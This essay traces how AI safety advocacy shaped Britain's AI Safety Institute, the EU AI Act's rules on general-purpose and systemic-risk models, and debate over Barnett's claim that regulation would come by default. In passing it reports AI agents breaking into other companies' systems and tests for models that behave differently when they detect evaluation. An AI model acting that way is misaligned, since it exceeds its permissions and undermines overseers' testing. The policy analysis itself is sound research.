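- Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI. Tony Blair is a former Labour prime minister and William Hague a former Conservative leader. They published on 13 June, after Sunak had announced early access, so they cannot have given him the idea.
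- Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, from an AI safety company, asked the taskforce to help other countries set up equivalents.

The idea of state testing was therefore available from several sources, including some outside the safety movement. The AI Council's briefing and the April announcement are also the best available guide to what Britain would have done otherwise. They describe a programme that was mainly meant to build British AI but also included safety tests.

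### The advisers around Sunak

The people who turned this programme into a safety institute held strong views on AI's dangers before they took office, or worked closely with others who did. Hogarth had called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and according to *The New York Times* he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after joining the taskforce.

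Hogarth wrote in a progress report for the UK government that he found only one specialist in frontier AI among the technology department's roughly 1,500 civil servants. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth credited him with materially influencing many of Britain's efforts on AI safety, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes him as a leading figure behind the summit.

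Clifford explained the thinking to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and companies were expected to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024. More investment reliably produced more capable systems, but even their developers could not predict what a new one would be able to do. Clifford based this argument on trends in the technology and did not mention any campaign in it. He told ChinaTalk that much of what happened in 2023 was due to Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act. He also said that having Google DeepMind in London had given politicians access to Hassabis.

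Unlike the American officials who came through CSET and RAND, Hogarth and Clifford were investors whom Sunak chose, and no account of their appointments mentions a placement paid for by a safety funder. Their appointments are better evidence that the safety movement's ideas had influence than that its organisations did. Without the campaigns of 2023, Hogarth would probably still have been worried about AI and available for the job. A less worried chair could have spent the £100 million as ministers had described in April.

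Cheung used policy analysis focused on ideas to study how policymakers responded to the high-profile models released in late 2022 and early 2023. Cheung attributes Britain's turn to AI safety to a sense of crisis and to fears for humanity. Cheung also regards the ability to define the problem as a distinct form of power over technology policy, and calls it "digital agenda-setting power".

In Cheung's account, an event came first, then an interpretation of it, then a policy, and the dates fit that order. But the order does not show how much credit advocates and companies each deserve, and both were describing AI as a possible threat to humanity in May 2023.

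### What the summit produced

A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, reported criticism of its narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Kamala Harris had only just confirmed that she would attend. Clifford told MPs that in the summer his team would probably have been satisfied with getting AI safety onto the international agenda. He listed four further results:

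- Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- They agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, with Yoshua Bengio as chair.
- Nine AI companies agreed to work with a group of Western and allied governments on testing their next models before release.
- Governments planned two more summits.

The testing agreement mattered most to the institute, although Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* points out that it was not binding. Clifford told MPs that the agreement was needed because companies lacked the secret knowledge to test for the worst cyber and biological threats, and because competition would now push them to release models sooner. He said OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival at the time. Both reasons would have appealed to a government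 even if it had never heard from an AI safety campaigner.

The summit's vocabulary is better evidence of the movement's reach. When Clifford visited Beijing to prepare for the summit, he found that Chinese researchers sorted AI's risks into categories much like those in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, such as AI that copies itself. He told ChinaTalk that he did not know how much of this came from the forum's discussions.

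### Were the later institutes copies?

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. By November 2024, an international network included ten such bodies, according to Britain's AI Safety Institute. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists Australia, France and the European Union among the network's other members.

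The release of ChatGPT does not explain why so many governments chose the same kind of body, and often the same name, within a year or so of Bletchley, though it reached them all at about the same time and might have led them to react alike without copying anyone. While preparing for the summit, Clifford had been surprised by how few countries had thought about what AI would do to them. The best-documented case of copying is Australia. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders there in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Olivia Shen, who helped to organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template.

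The American institute had stronger domestic origins. Biden's order had already required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models, and the new institute was set up within NIST. Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety* describes how NIST also brought companies, universities and advocacy groups into a consortium of 200 members. Even without Britain's example, NIST would probably have had a small testing unit, perhaps under another name. The American institute had about a tenth of the British institute's budget.

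The other governments had less reason to act alone. South Korea, for instance, had a reason to set up its own institute because it was due to host the next summit. Unlike the early AI laws of US states, these institutes spread by imitation, so the ten of them are closer to two independent pieces of evidence, one from London and one from Washington, that governments would have built testing bodies anyway. If Sunak had kept to the April plan for the taskforce, there might have been two or three such bodies by the end of 2024.

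### New names and a cooler tone

By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments were talking mainly about AI's economic benefits. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and both the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose new tasks included resisting foreign regulation of American technology. Kraus notes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI that month did not contain the word "safety".

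*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes the British change as a sharp turn towards the US government's priorities. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for safety laws, warns of a dangerous narrowing of focus. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

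The institute did narrow its scope. In 2023 it promised to study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In 2025 it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it kept the tests that the safety movement cared about most. In May 2026 its researchers were studying cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people, and whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Civil-rights groups and critics of present-day AI had wanted most of the work it dropped.

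### Why the institutes survived

Labour defeated Sunak's party in July 2024 and kept his institute. The new government also hired Clifford to write a plan for AI and the economy, according to Sifted's *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*. Before the election Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it was slow to legislate and the promised law did not arrive. The institute, however, outlasted the attention that had led to its creation. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for it to the office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. This placed the institute closer to the centre of power, although the main purpose of the reorganisation was to promote growth and better public services.

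By then the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute reported safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. Its findings came out six days after the announcement. The institute says it also signed agreements to work with Germany and Australia.

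The best-supported explanation for this survival is usefulness to the security services. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and other staff came from the intelligence services. The institute shares some unpublished research with selected government agencies. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the institute's partnership with the United States builds on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In October 2024, Biden told the American institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 but kept testing for security threats.

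Inertia fits the American case better than the British one. The American institute was a small office with a new name, which was easy to leave alone, and closing it would have saved little. Inertia is a poor explanation for the British institute's larger budget and move to the prime minister's office. It also did not save Project Impact, the American disaster programme that Birkland describes. Like Project Impact, the British institute had no mandate from the legislature, but it had supporters in the intelligence services, both main parties and even the companies it tested.

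The companies could safely support the institute because it had no power over them. It can't block a release or certify that a model is safe, and it doesn't see how companies train their models. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. A body that could have delayed a profitable model would have made enemies. The institute has therefore lasted partly because advocates won so little power for it.

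People from the safety movement helped by working at the institute. Many of its researchers turned down far higher pay at AI companies, and its tests would have been less useful without them. Outside campaigners seem to have mattered less, since their objections in February 2025 did not stop the government from renaming the institute and narrowing its remit.

### Britain without safety advocates

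Britain would almost certainly have had a taskforce on foundation models without organised safety advocacy, because ministers announced it before the campaigns of 2023 began. The taskforce would have had perhaps an even chance of becoming a permanent body that tests frontier models. The AI Council had asked for a proving ground, security officials had their own reasons to want one, and the company heads were willing to open their models to testing. A world summit devoted to safety would have been less likely, at perhaps one in three, because it depended on Sunak's conviction that the danger was urgent and on other leaders' willingness to take it seriously.

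Acting later would have achieved less. Sunak was out of office by July 2024, and Clifford doubted that China would have signed even the Bletchley declaration if the summit had been held six months later. A testing body founded in 2025 would have started in the political climate of the Paris summit, when fewer governments were ready to copy it.

Advocates and the officials who shared their concerns had the most influence on the content of the policy. Without them, a British testing body would probably have checked models for reliability, bias and cyber threats, but done little work on whether AI could deceive its testers or escape human control. It might have lasted just as long, because the security services would have found it about as useful.

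## Europe's rules for general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2026

Britain's institute can test a frontier model only if the developer agrees. The EU instead imposed legal duties, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Act is the best case for telling ChatGPT's influence apart from that of advocates, because EU institutions wrote dated drafts before and after its release on 30 November 2022.

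The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency, which passes to a different government every six months, writes the Council's drafts.

| Date | Text | Treatment of GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No rules |
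| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Article 52a largely exempts it |
| 13 May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Articles 4a to 4c create duties for systems that others may use for high-risk purposes |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Some duties, with the details left to the Commission |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Article 28b creates duties for all foundation models |
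| 28 November 2023 | Spanish presidency's compromise | Duties for all GPAI models, and more for those above 10^26 operations or with 10,000 business users |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all GPAI models, and more for those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |

### GPAI enters the text before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for a system that screened job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) published minutes in which Commission officials saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". A small firm that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would therefore have been responsible for the whole system, including the parts it could not inspect.

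According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the explanatory text of the Slovenian draft provided that selling a general-purpose AI (GPAI) system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the law. Google had similarly asked for the law to put most duties on "deployers", the businesses that use a general model for a particular purpose, and offered only to give those businesses information.

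France then took over the presidency and deleted the exemption. Under its draft, GPAI providers would have to meet some of the rules for high-risk AI and help their customers meet the rest. Providers would check their own compliance, and small firms would be exempt. France made this change more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

The industry protested through the summer and autumn of 2022. Google told the Commission in July that general-purpose AI systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which had followed the French one, that the law needed no section on general-purpose AI. In September BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped create, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the French approach. The US government also warned, in a paper it sent that month, that the duties could be "technically difficult, and in some cases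 impossible".

This lobbying delayed the rules but did not remove them. The position that ministers adopted on 6 December would have applied certain high-risk requirements to GPAI only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written a further legal act (Council of the EU, 2022). Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half.

The member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on the text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, and ministers adopted it unchanged on 6 December, so they were not reacting to ChatGPT. Europe would therefore have had some rules for GPAI even if OpenAI had never released the chatbot, though probably weak ones and probably not before 2025.

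### Who caused the reversal of 2022?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which later organised the pause letter, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico profile, credits FLI with influencing some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act and winning several arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act for the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff pragmatic and praised their legal and technical expertise.

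The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noticed the gap early, publishing its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, almost four months before the Slovenian draft. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* (2026), Risto Uuk, who runs FLI's European policy work, recalls that FLI and others told the Commission that summer that its proposal did not address general-purpose models. Uuk has an interest in saying so, but the dates support him.

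Stronger evidence seems to come from May 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed new Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) dates the paper to 1 May. Twelve days later, France circulated a draft that also added Articles 4a, 4b and 4c.

The shared article number is weaker evidence of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) influence than it looks, because FLI probably fitted its proposal to France's numbering. FLI's paper said that France was already considering moving the rules to Article 4a, that several governments had commented on the Slovenian draft, and that committees in Parliament had suggested their own amendments. The proposals also differed in content. FLI wanted an independent body to assess each general-purpose AI system before sale, whereas France let providers assess their own systems.

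France justified its draft by calling for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", meaning between the companies that build general models and those that adapt them. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, had argued in a paper that spring that exempting GPAI would leave small European businesses with duties they might not be able to meet, and FLI quoted ALLAI at length. In a draft opinion for a parliamentary committee, Voss had proposed that the Act cover GPAI. In *Inside Europe’s fight for ethical AI*, Williams quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor who wrote a report on the Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute, as saying that the Slovenian text had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". Williams attributes France's "major U-turn" to the backlash against that text.

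None of this depended on fear of catastrophe. Even FLI's paper left out extinction and loss of control. It described GPT-3's bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that had told someone to kill themselves. FLI also stressed that nearly all the companies concerned were American or Chinese, which made regulation more attractive to European governments.

There is little sign that small firms led the backlash. They mattered mainly because others argued on their behalf. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign the BSA letter, but that was four months after the French draft. Another network, Allied for Startups, did sign, and its sponsors included Google, Microsoft and Meta.

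France, then, made the decision, for reasons that a broad group of critics had given. Minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May 2022 show that governments were divided, with some insisting that the law should not cover GPAI at all. France's interests probably mattered as well. In 2022 the duties would have fallen mostly on American companies, but by November 2023 France had a promising model developer of its own, Mistral, and opposed binding rules for such models. Industrial interest explains both positions better than a change of mind about safety does.

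The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was an early and skilful member of the coalition. In October 2022 it brought together ten civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, in a letter demanding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Without FLI, the other critics would have made nearly the same case to the same officials, and France would probably (perhaps 80%) still have reversed the Slovenian exemption. Models released before ChatGPT also drew policymakers' attention. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* cited GPT-3, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion to explain why policymakers were already debating the subject.

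### Eleven days in April 2023

ChatGPT's effect in Parliament was not immediate. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Reuters that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth. "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," he said. That month, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) concluded that Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question, which it attributed to lobbying by technology companies.

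Parliament changed course within weeks. In March Tudorache and his fellow negotiator, Brando Benifei, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. MEPs reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, more than in any other month of the year up to October. Over 11 days in April, a small group of MEPs agreed on new duties for foundation models. Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed the talks in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, using interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to them.

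Parliament adopted the result, Article 28b, in June. *A law for foundation models* (Zenner, 2023) emphasizes three of its nine duties. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, design and test their models to meet minimum standards, and document how the models worked. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

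Zenner called the article a "swiftly drafted and fragile political compromise" and the product of a first brainstorming at the end of Parliament's negotiations. This suggests that advocates did not have a finished text ready. When the policy window opened, MEPs wrote much of the proposal themselves. The April talks centred on copyright, which the pause letter had not mentioned but artists and publishers were already fighting over in court.

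The word "corrigibility" in Article 28b does point to the safety movement. The article would have required appropriate levels of corrigibility, a term from AI safety research for a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Somebody familiar with that research, inside or outside Parliament, had influenced the text. The word does not appear in the duties of the final Act.

ChatGPT therefore sped up the Council's plan and also led Parliament to write into the law itself the duties that the Council had left for the Commission to decide later. Parliament also applied those duties to the underlying models, whether or not anyone used the models for a high-risk purpose.

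### Where the systemic-risk tier came from

Article 28b imposed the same duties on a university spin-off as on OpenAI. Critics found this too broad, and Zenner proposed limiting the duties to "systemic foundation models". He based the idea on the Digital Services Act, an EU law with extra duties for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under his proposal, the Commission would identify the most important models by criteria such as the money invested in them, the computation used to train them, their capabilities and the number of downloads.

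Zenner's main reason was competition. He argued that applying every duty to every developer would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could easily afford to comply. He described the warnings of extinction and cited both open letters of 2023, but concluded that AGI and the AI Act were "not really a good fit" and that governments should deal with a rogue AI internationally. The idea of a special class of "systemic" models thus came at least partly from platform regulation and worries about monopoly.

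By October the Council was considering a different version, for "very capable foundation models" whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". It would have introduced independent auditors and regular outside testing, which was much closer to the safety movement's concerns. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on the governance of advanced AI, had published a report on the dangers of such "cutting-edge" models and estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top category. No available document shows who wrote the October version, but official opinion had changed a lot. A few years earlier the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had asked the Commission's expert group on AI to draw red lines for systems "that people can no longer understand and control", but nobody took him seriously, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

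Companies also helped shape the tier. Microsoft sent governments a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable models. A narrow tier suited Microsoft because it freed all its smaller models from regulation. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier, although in September it had suggested covering only the most capable models, and only when they were used for high-risk purposes.

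The compute threshold appeared last. On 28 November, a note by the Spanish presidency, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put it at 10^26 floating-point operations. Biden's executive order, signed 29 days earlier, used the same figure. The Spanish officials may well have taken it from the order, in which case RAND's work in Washington also influenced European law. But the number was also circulating among researchers, so the officials could have got it from them instead.

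Ten days later the negotiators settled on 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Spanish draft's threshold. No existing model had reached the Spanish threshold, but outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, which put it above the final one. The models that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had released by then were well below it. The trilogue was secret, so it is unclear who proposed the lower number, but Parliament had more reason to want it than the Council did.

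Under the final law, as summarised in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify, though its developer can argue that it is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

### What could France, Germany and Italy have removed?

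The tier nearly failed in November 2023. France and Germany opposed it by the second week of the month, and on 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner said that at that moment he would have given the Act a 0% or 10% chance of passing. The following week, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves, with binding rules only for particular applications.

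Mistral had 18 employees and had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, helped found the company and led its lobbying. He argued that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models, and helped organise a letter of protest from 150 European companies. Aleph Alpha had money from the German companies SAP and Bosch and strong support in the German government. Mistral and Aleph Alpha persuaded governments more easily than Google and Microsoft had, because ministers could present the two small companies' demands as a defence of European industry.

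FLI answered with a campaign called "Save the EU AI Act", and its president, Max Tegmark, publicly criticised O for lobbying on his former portfolio. The changes to the text during those weeks give some idea of what opponents of the rules won and failed to win.

| Duties for the most capable models | Plan of October 2023 | Draft of 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Under consideration | None | None |
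| Compute threshold | Not set | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Testing | Regular tests by outsiders | Evaluation by the developer | Evaluation by the developer, including adversarial tests |
| Reducing risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not specified | Yes | Yes |

The opponents got rid of outside audits, which Microsoft had also wanted to avoid, but they did not get self-regulation. Under EU voting rules, a minority can block a law in the Council only if it includes at least four countries, so France, Germany and Italy needed another ally despite having almost half the EU's population. Parliament also refused to give way. Voss, who had objected to broad rules in March, wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, as Parliament was asking. According to *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer,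 2023), the Commission's compromise that November still included documentation and official monitoring for especially powerful models.

So the tier was still in the official drafts before the last trilogue, and it was mostly MEPs and officials who had kept it there. They had a mandate from June and a deadline, because the European elections of June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and Commission. Creative industries were also pressing for transparency about training data. There is no evidence that FLI's campaign changed a government's vote. It may have encouraged Parliament to hold out, and a generous estimate is that it raised the tier's chance of surviving those weeks by 10 percentage points.

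Corporate Europe Observatory makes almost the opposite charge, that the advocates' talk of existential risk helped technology companies by giving them access to political leaders and distracting attention from present harms. In 2023, senior Commission officials did hold 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with companies and trade associations, and only 12 with civil society. But the companies would have had most of this access anyway, as they did in 2021 and 2022, when few people in Brussels discussed extinction. FLI and the digital rights groups mostly wanted the same thing on GPAI. So did critics of the safety movement such as Timnit Gebru, who joined in the AI Now Institute's April 2023 brief, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

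### The code of practice

The negotiators left the details of the duties to a code of practice. Companies need not sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the law. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part in the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

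Advocates' ideas are easier to find in the code of practice than in the Act. Signatories must analyse four risks in their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters of 2023, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the rules on reducing risk. Recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage without binding force, had already mentioned AI that copies itself and problems of "alignment with human intent". Some of that wording matches a code of conduct that the G7 governments had agreed in October 2023, so it reached the Act through international diplomacy as well as Brussels lobbying.

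Some of the Act's own negotiators feared concessions to the United States (Meyer 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in *Coded for Privileged Access* that technology companies had won a much weaker code than they might otherwise have faced. As in Britain, concerns about catastrophe survived the drafting better than concerns about bias. The four risks that every signatory must analyse do not include risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

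### Enforcement on schedule

The GPAI duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU passed the AI omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for most high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The omnibus thus delayed the rules at the core of the Commission's original proposal but kept the date for the GPAI rules, which the proposal did not include.

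On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and take a model off the market. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, had more than 125 employees, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at only 36 people.

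The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says there were more than 30 recipients. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

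By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One possible weakness is its definition of a GPAI model, which leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The rules may therefore not cover an accident during testing, though they would clearly apply to the same model once it was released. Microsoft had asked in 2023 for an exemption for models not yet on the market, although the Council had already excluded pure research and development in its 2022 text.

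Legislators had fixed the starting date for the Commission's powers two years before, so incidents did not create those powers, but they did give officials a reason to use them. People close to the safety movement are now helping to decide how the powers are used. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long worked on existential risk at Cambridge, chairs the panel of scientists that advises the AI Office, and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society is its vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

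### Two answers for one law

The EU would almost certainly have regulated GPAI even without organised safety advocacy, but it would have been much less certain to adopt the stricter rules for systemic risk. The estimates below are judgements, and they assume that OpenAI still releases ChatGPT and that consumer groups, digital rights groups and artists campaign as they did.

| Without safety advocacy | GPAI covered at all | Systemic-risk tier |
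|---|---|---|
| Would it have come? | About 95% | About 55% |
| When? | In the same law, at about the same time | In the same law, or probably not before the late 2020s |
| With what content? | Much the same documentation and copyright duties | More about market power and cybersecurity, less about loss of control |
| For how long? | As long as now | As long as now, if legislators had passed it |

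The 95% figure is based on the drafts. Governments had agreed to cover general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, to be fair to European firms, and ChatGPT then made it impossible for Parliament to avoid the subject. The Future of Life Institute may have sped up the French draft by a few months, but this had little effect on the final date because the whole Act had to wait for Parliament's position and the trilogue.

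Zenner's argument about competition, the example of the Digital Services Act and Microsoft's interest in a narrow law also contributed to the systemic-risk tier, and could have produced a special category without any safety movement. That category might have covered models with many business users, as the Spanish draft partly did, and left out a powerful model with few customers. The estimate is only 55% because three large governments wanted no such tier, and a category justified by competition alone would have been easy to give up in negotiations once Mistral complained. If the tier had failed in December 2023, its supporters would have had to start again with a new Parliament, in the political climate that led Britain to rename its safety institute.

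Once the tier was law, it no longer depended much on advocates. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules by signing an order, but changing the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. The EU used that procedure in 2026 and left the general-purpose AI rules on schedule.

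## The argument that regulation would have come by default, November 2023 to December 2024

On 1 November 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that substantial AI regulation would come whether or not safety advocates kept campaigning for it. Biden had signed his executive order two days earlier, and the Bletchley summit opened the day the essay came out. Barnett published it on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, websites where much of the safety movement debates strategy. Many readers there had spent years working on AI policy, and some of them disagreed strongly.

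### Barnett's argument

Barnett was attacking an assumption common in writing about AI risk, that society would ignore the danger until too late. In a story by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, for example, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public soon forgets it. Stefan Schubert, who studies how people think about large risks, had objected that harm from a new and poorly understood technology would alarm people far more than another oil spill. The case against this assumption has four steps:

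1. Governments generally regulate a frightening new technology.
2. The response to AI in 2023 fits that pattern, although AI had done little harm so far.
3. AI will improve visibly over years, so people will have time to study its dangers and tighten the rules.
4. Substantial regulation will therefore come by default, and advocates should work on its quality.

Barnett offered the claim about frightening technologies as a starting assumption and gave little evidence for it. In a reply, Harrison Durland asked for case studies or base rates showing how often political talk leads to action. The general evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed had seen no change in policy after four years, and mass shootings led to more gun bills but had no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions. Another commenter pointed out that tobacco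 and asbestos companies held off serious regulation for decades, although the harm they caused was easier to understand than AI's. Governments eventually acted, so these cases fit Barnett's claim only if regulation that comes decades late still counts as coming "by default".

The evidence from 2023 was the pause letter, a congressional hearing, the extinction statement, the executive order, the British summit and press coverage. Barnett thought their timing showed that they were prompted by progress in language models rather than by a special push from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. But advocates organised both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and RAND helped to draft part of the executive order. Three of the six items therefore involved the advocacy whose importance Barnett was questioning.

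The claim about gradual progress matters because no legislature could respond to an AI that went from harmless to uncontrollable within weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had thought such a jump likely. Barnett expected dangers to appear in weaker models first and officials to listen to experts who studied them. Sammy Martin, who broadly agreed, argued in a reply that governments had done little before 2023 because officials had not yet understood the evidence. On this view, their earlier inaction is weak evidence of how they would act once they understood it.

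Barnett worried more about hasty regulation than about a lack of it. The essay's example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 1998. It made bypassing a digital lock illegal even for people who did not intend to infringe copyright, and some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett therefore preferred expert work on the details of AI policy to broad public campaigns.

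In the essay, Barnett also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated environment, question it after altering its weights, use a second model as a lie detector, or examine its internal workings for hidden aims. If "transformative" AI arrived before 2035, the range rose to 75–94%.

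### The replies

One commenter answered that the gains of 2023 did not "just happen" but took a huge amount of effort, much of it by people in the AI safety community, and that the right lesson was to do more of what had worked. Another thought most of the recent gains would not have occurred without this work, and expected advocates to become more necessary as opponents of regulation lobbied more.

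Ulrik Horn, replying to Barnett, cited a ranking of think tanks on AI that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute. Siebe Rozendal put little weight on the ranking, because some barely known institutes also placed well, but agreed with the general point. Rozendal argued that years of groundwork had let respected outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio read the case for AI risk and speak openly about it. On this account, the influence came from the movement's whole history rather than its 2023 campaigns.

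One commenter replied that without people worried about extinction, the administration's actions would probably have looked more like the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The text of the executive order supports this, since the Blueprint contains nothing like the order's duty to report large training runs. But the commenter also saw "plenty of appetite" for AI regulation that had nothing to do with extinction, and Barnett agreed. Both expected regulation in any case and thought its content was still open.

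The Blueprint seems to have had little effect. Only five of the fifteen federal departments mentioned it by name in any public document, and Lage (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint*, concluded that direct executive orders and public concern after prominent AI releases probably influenced agencies more. The study is exploratory, but it suggests that a binding order with the Blueprint's content would have changed how agencies used AI. Such an order would have done almost nothing about frontier developers.

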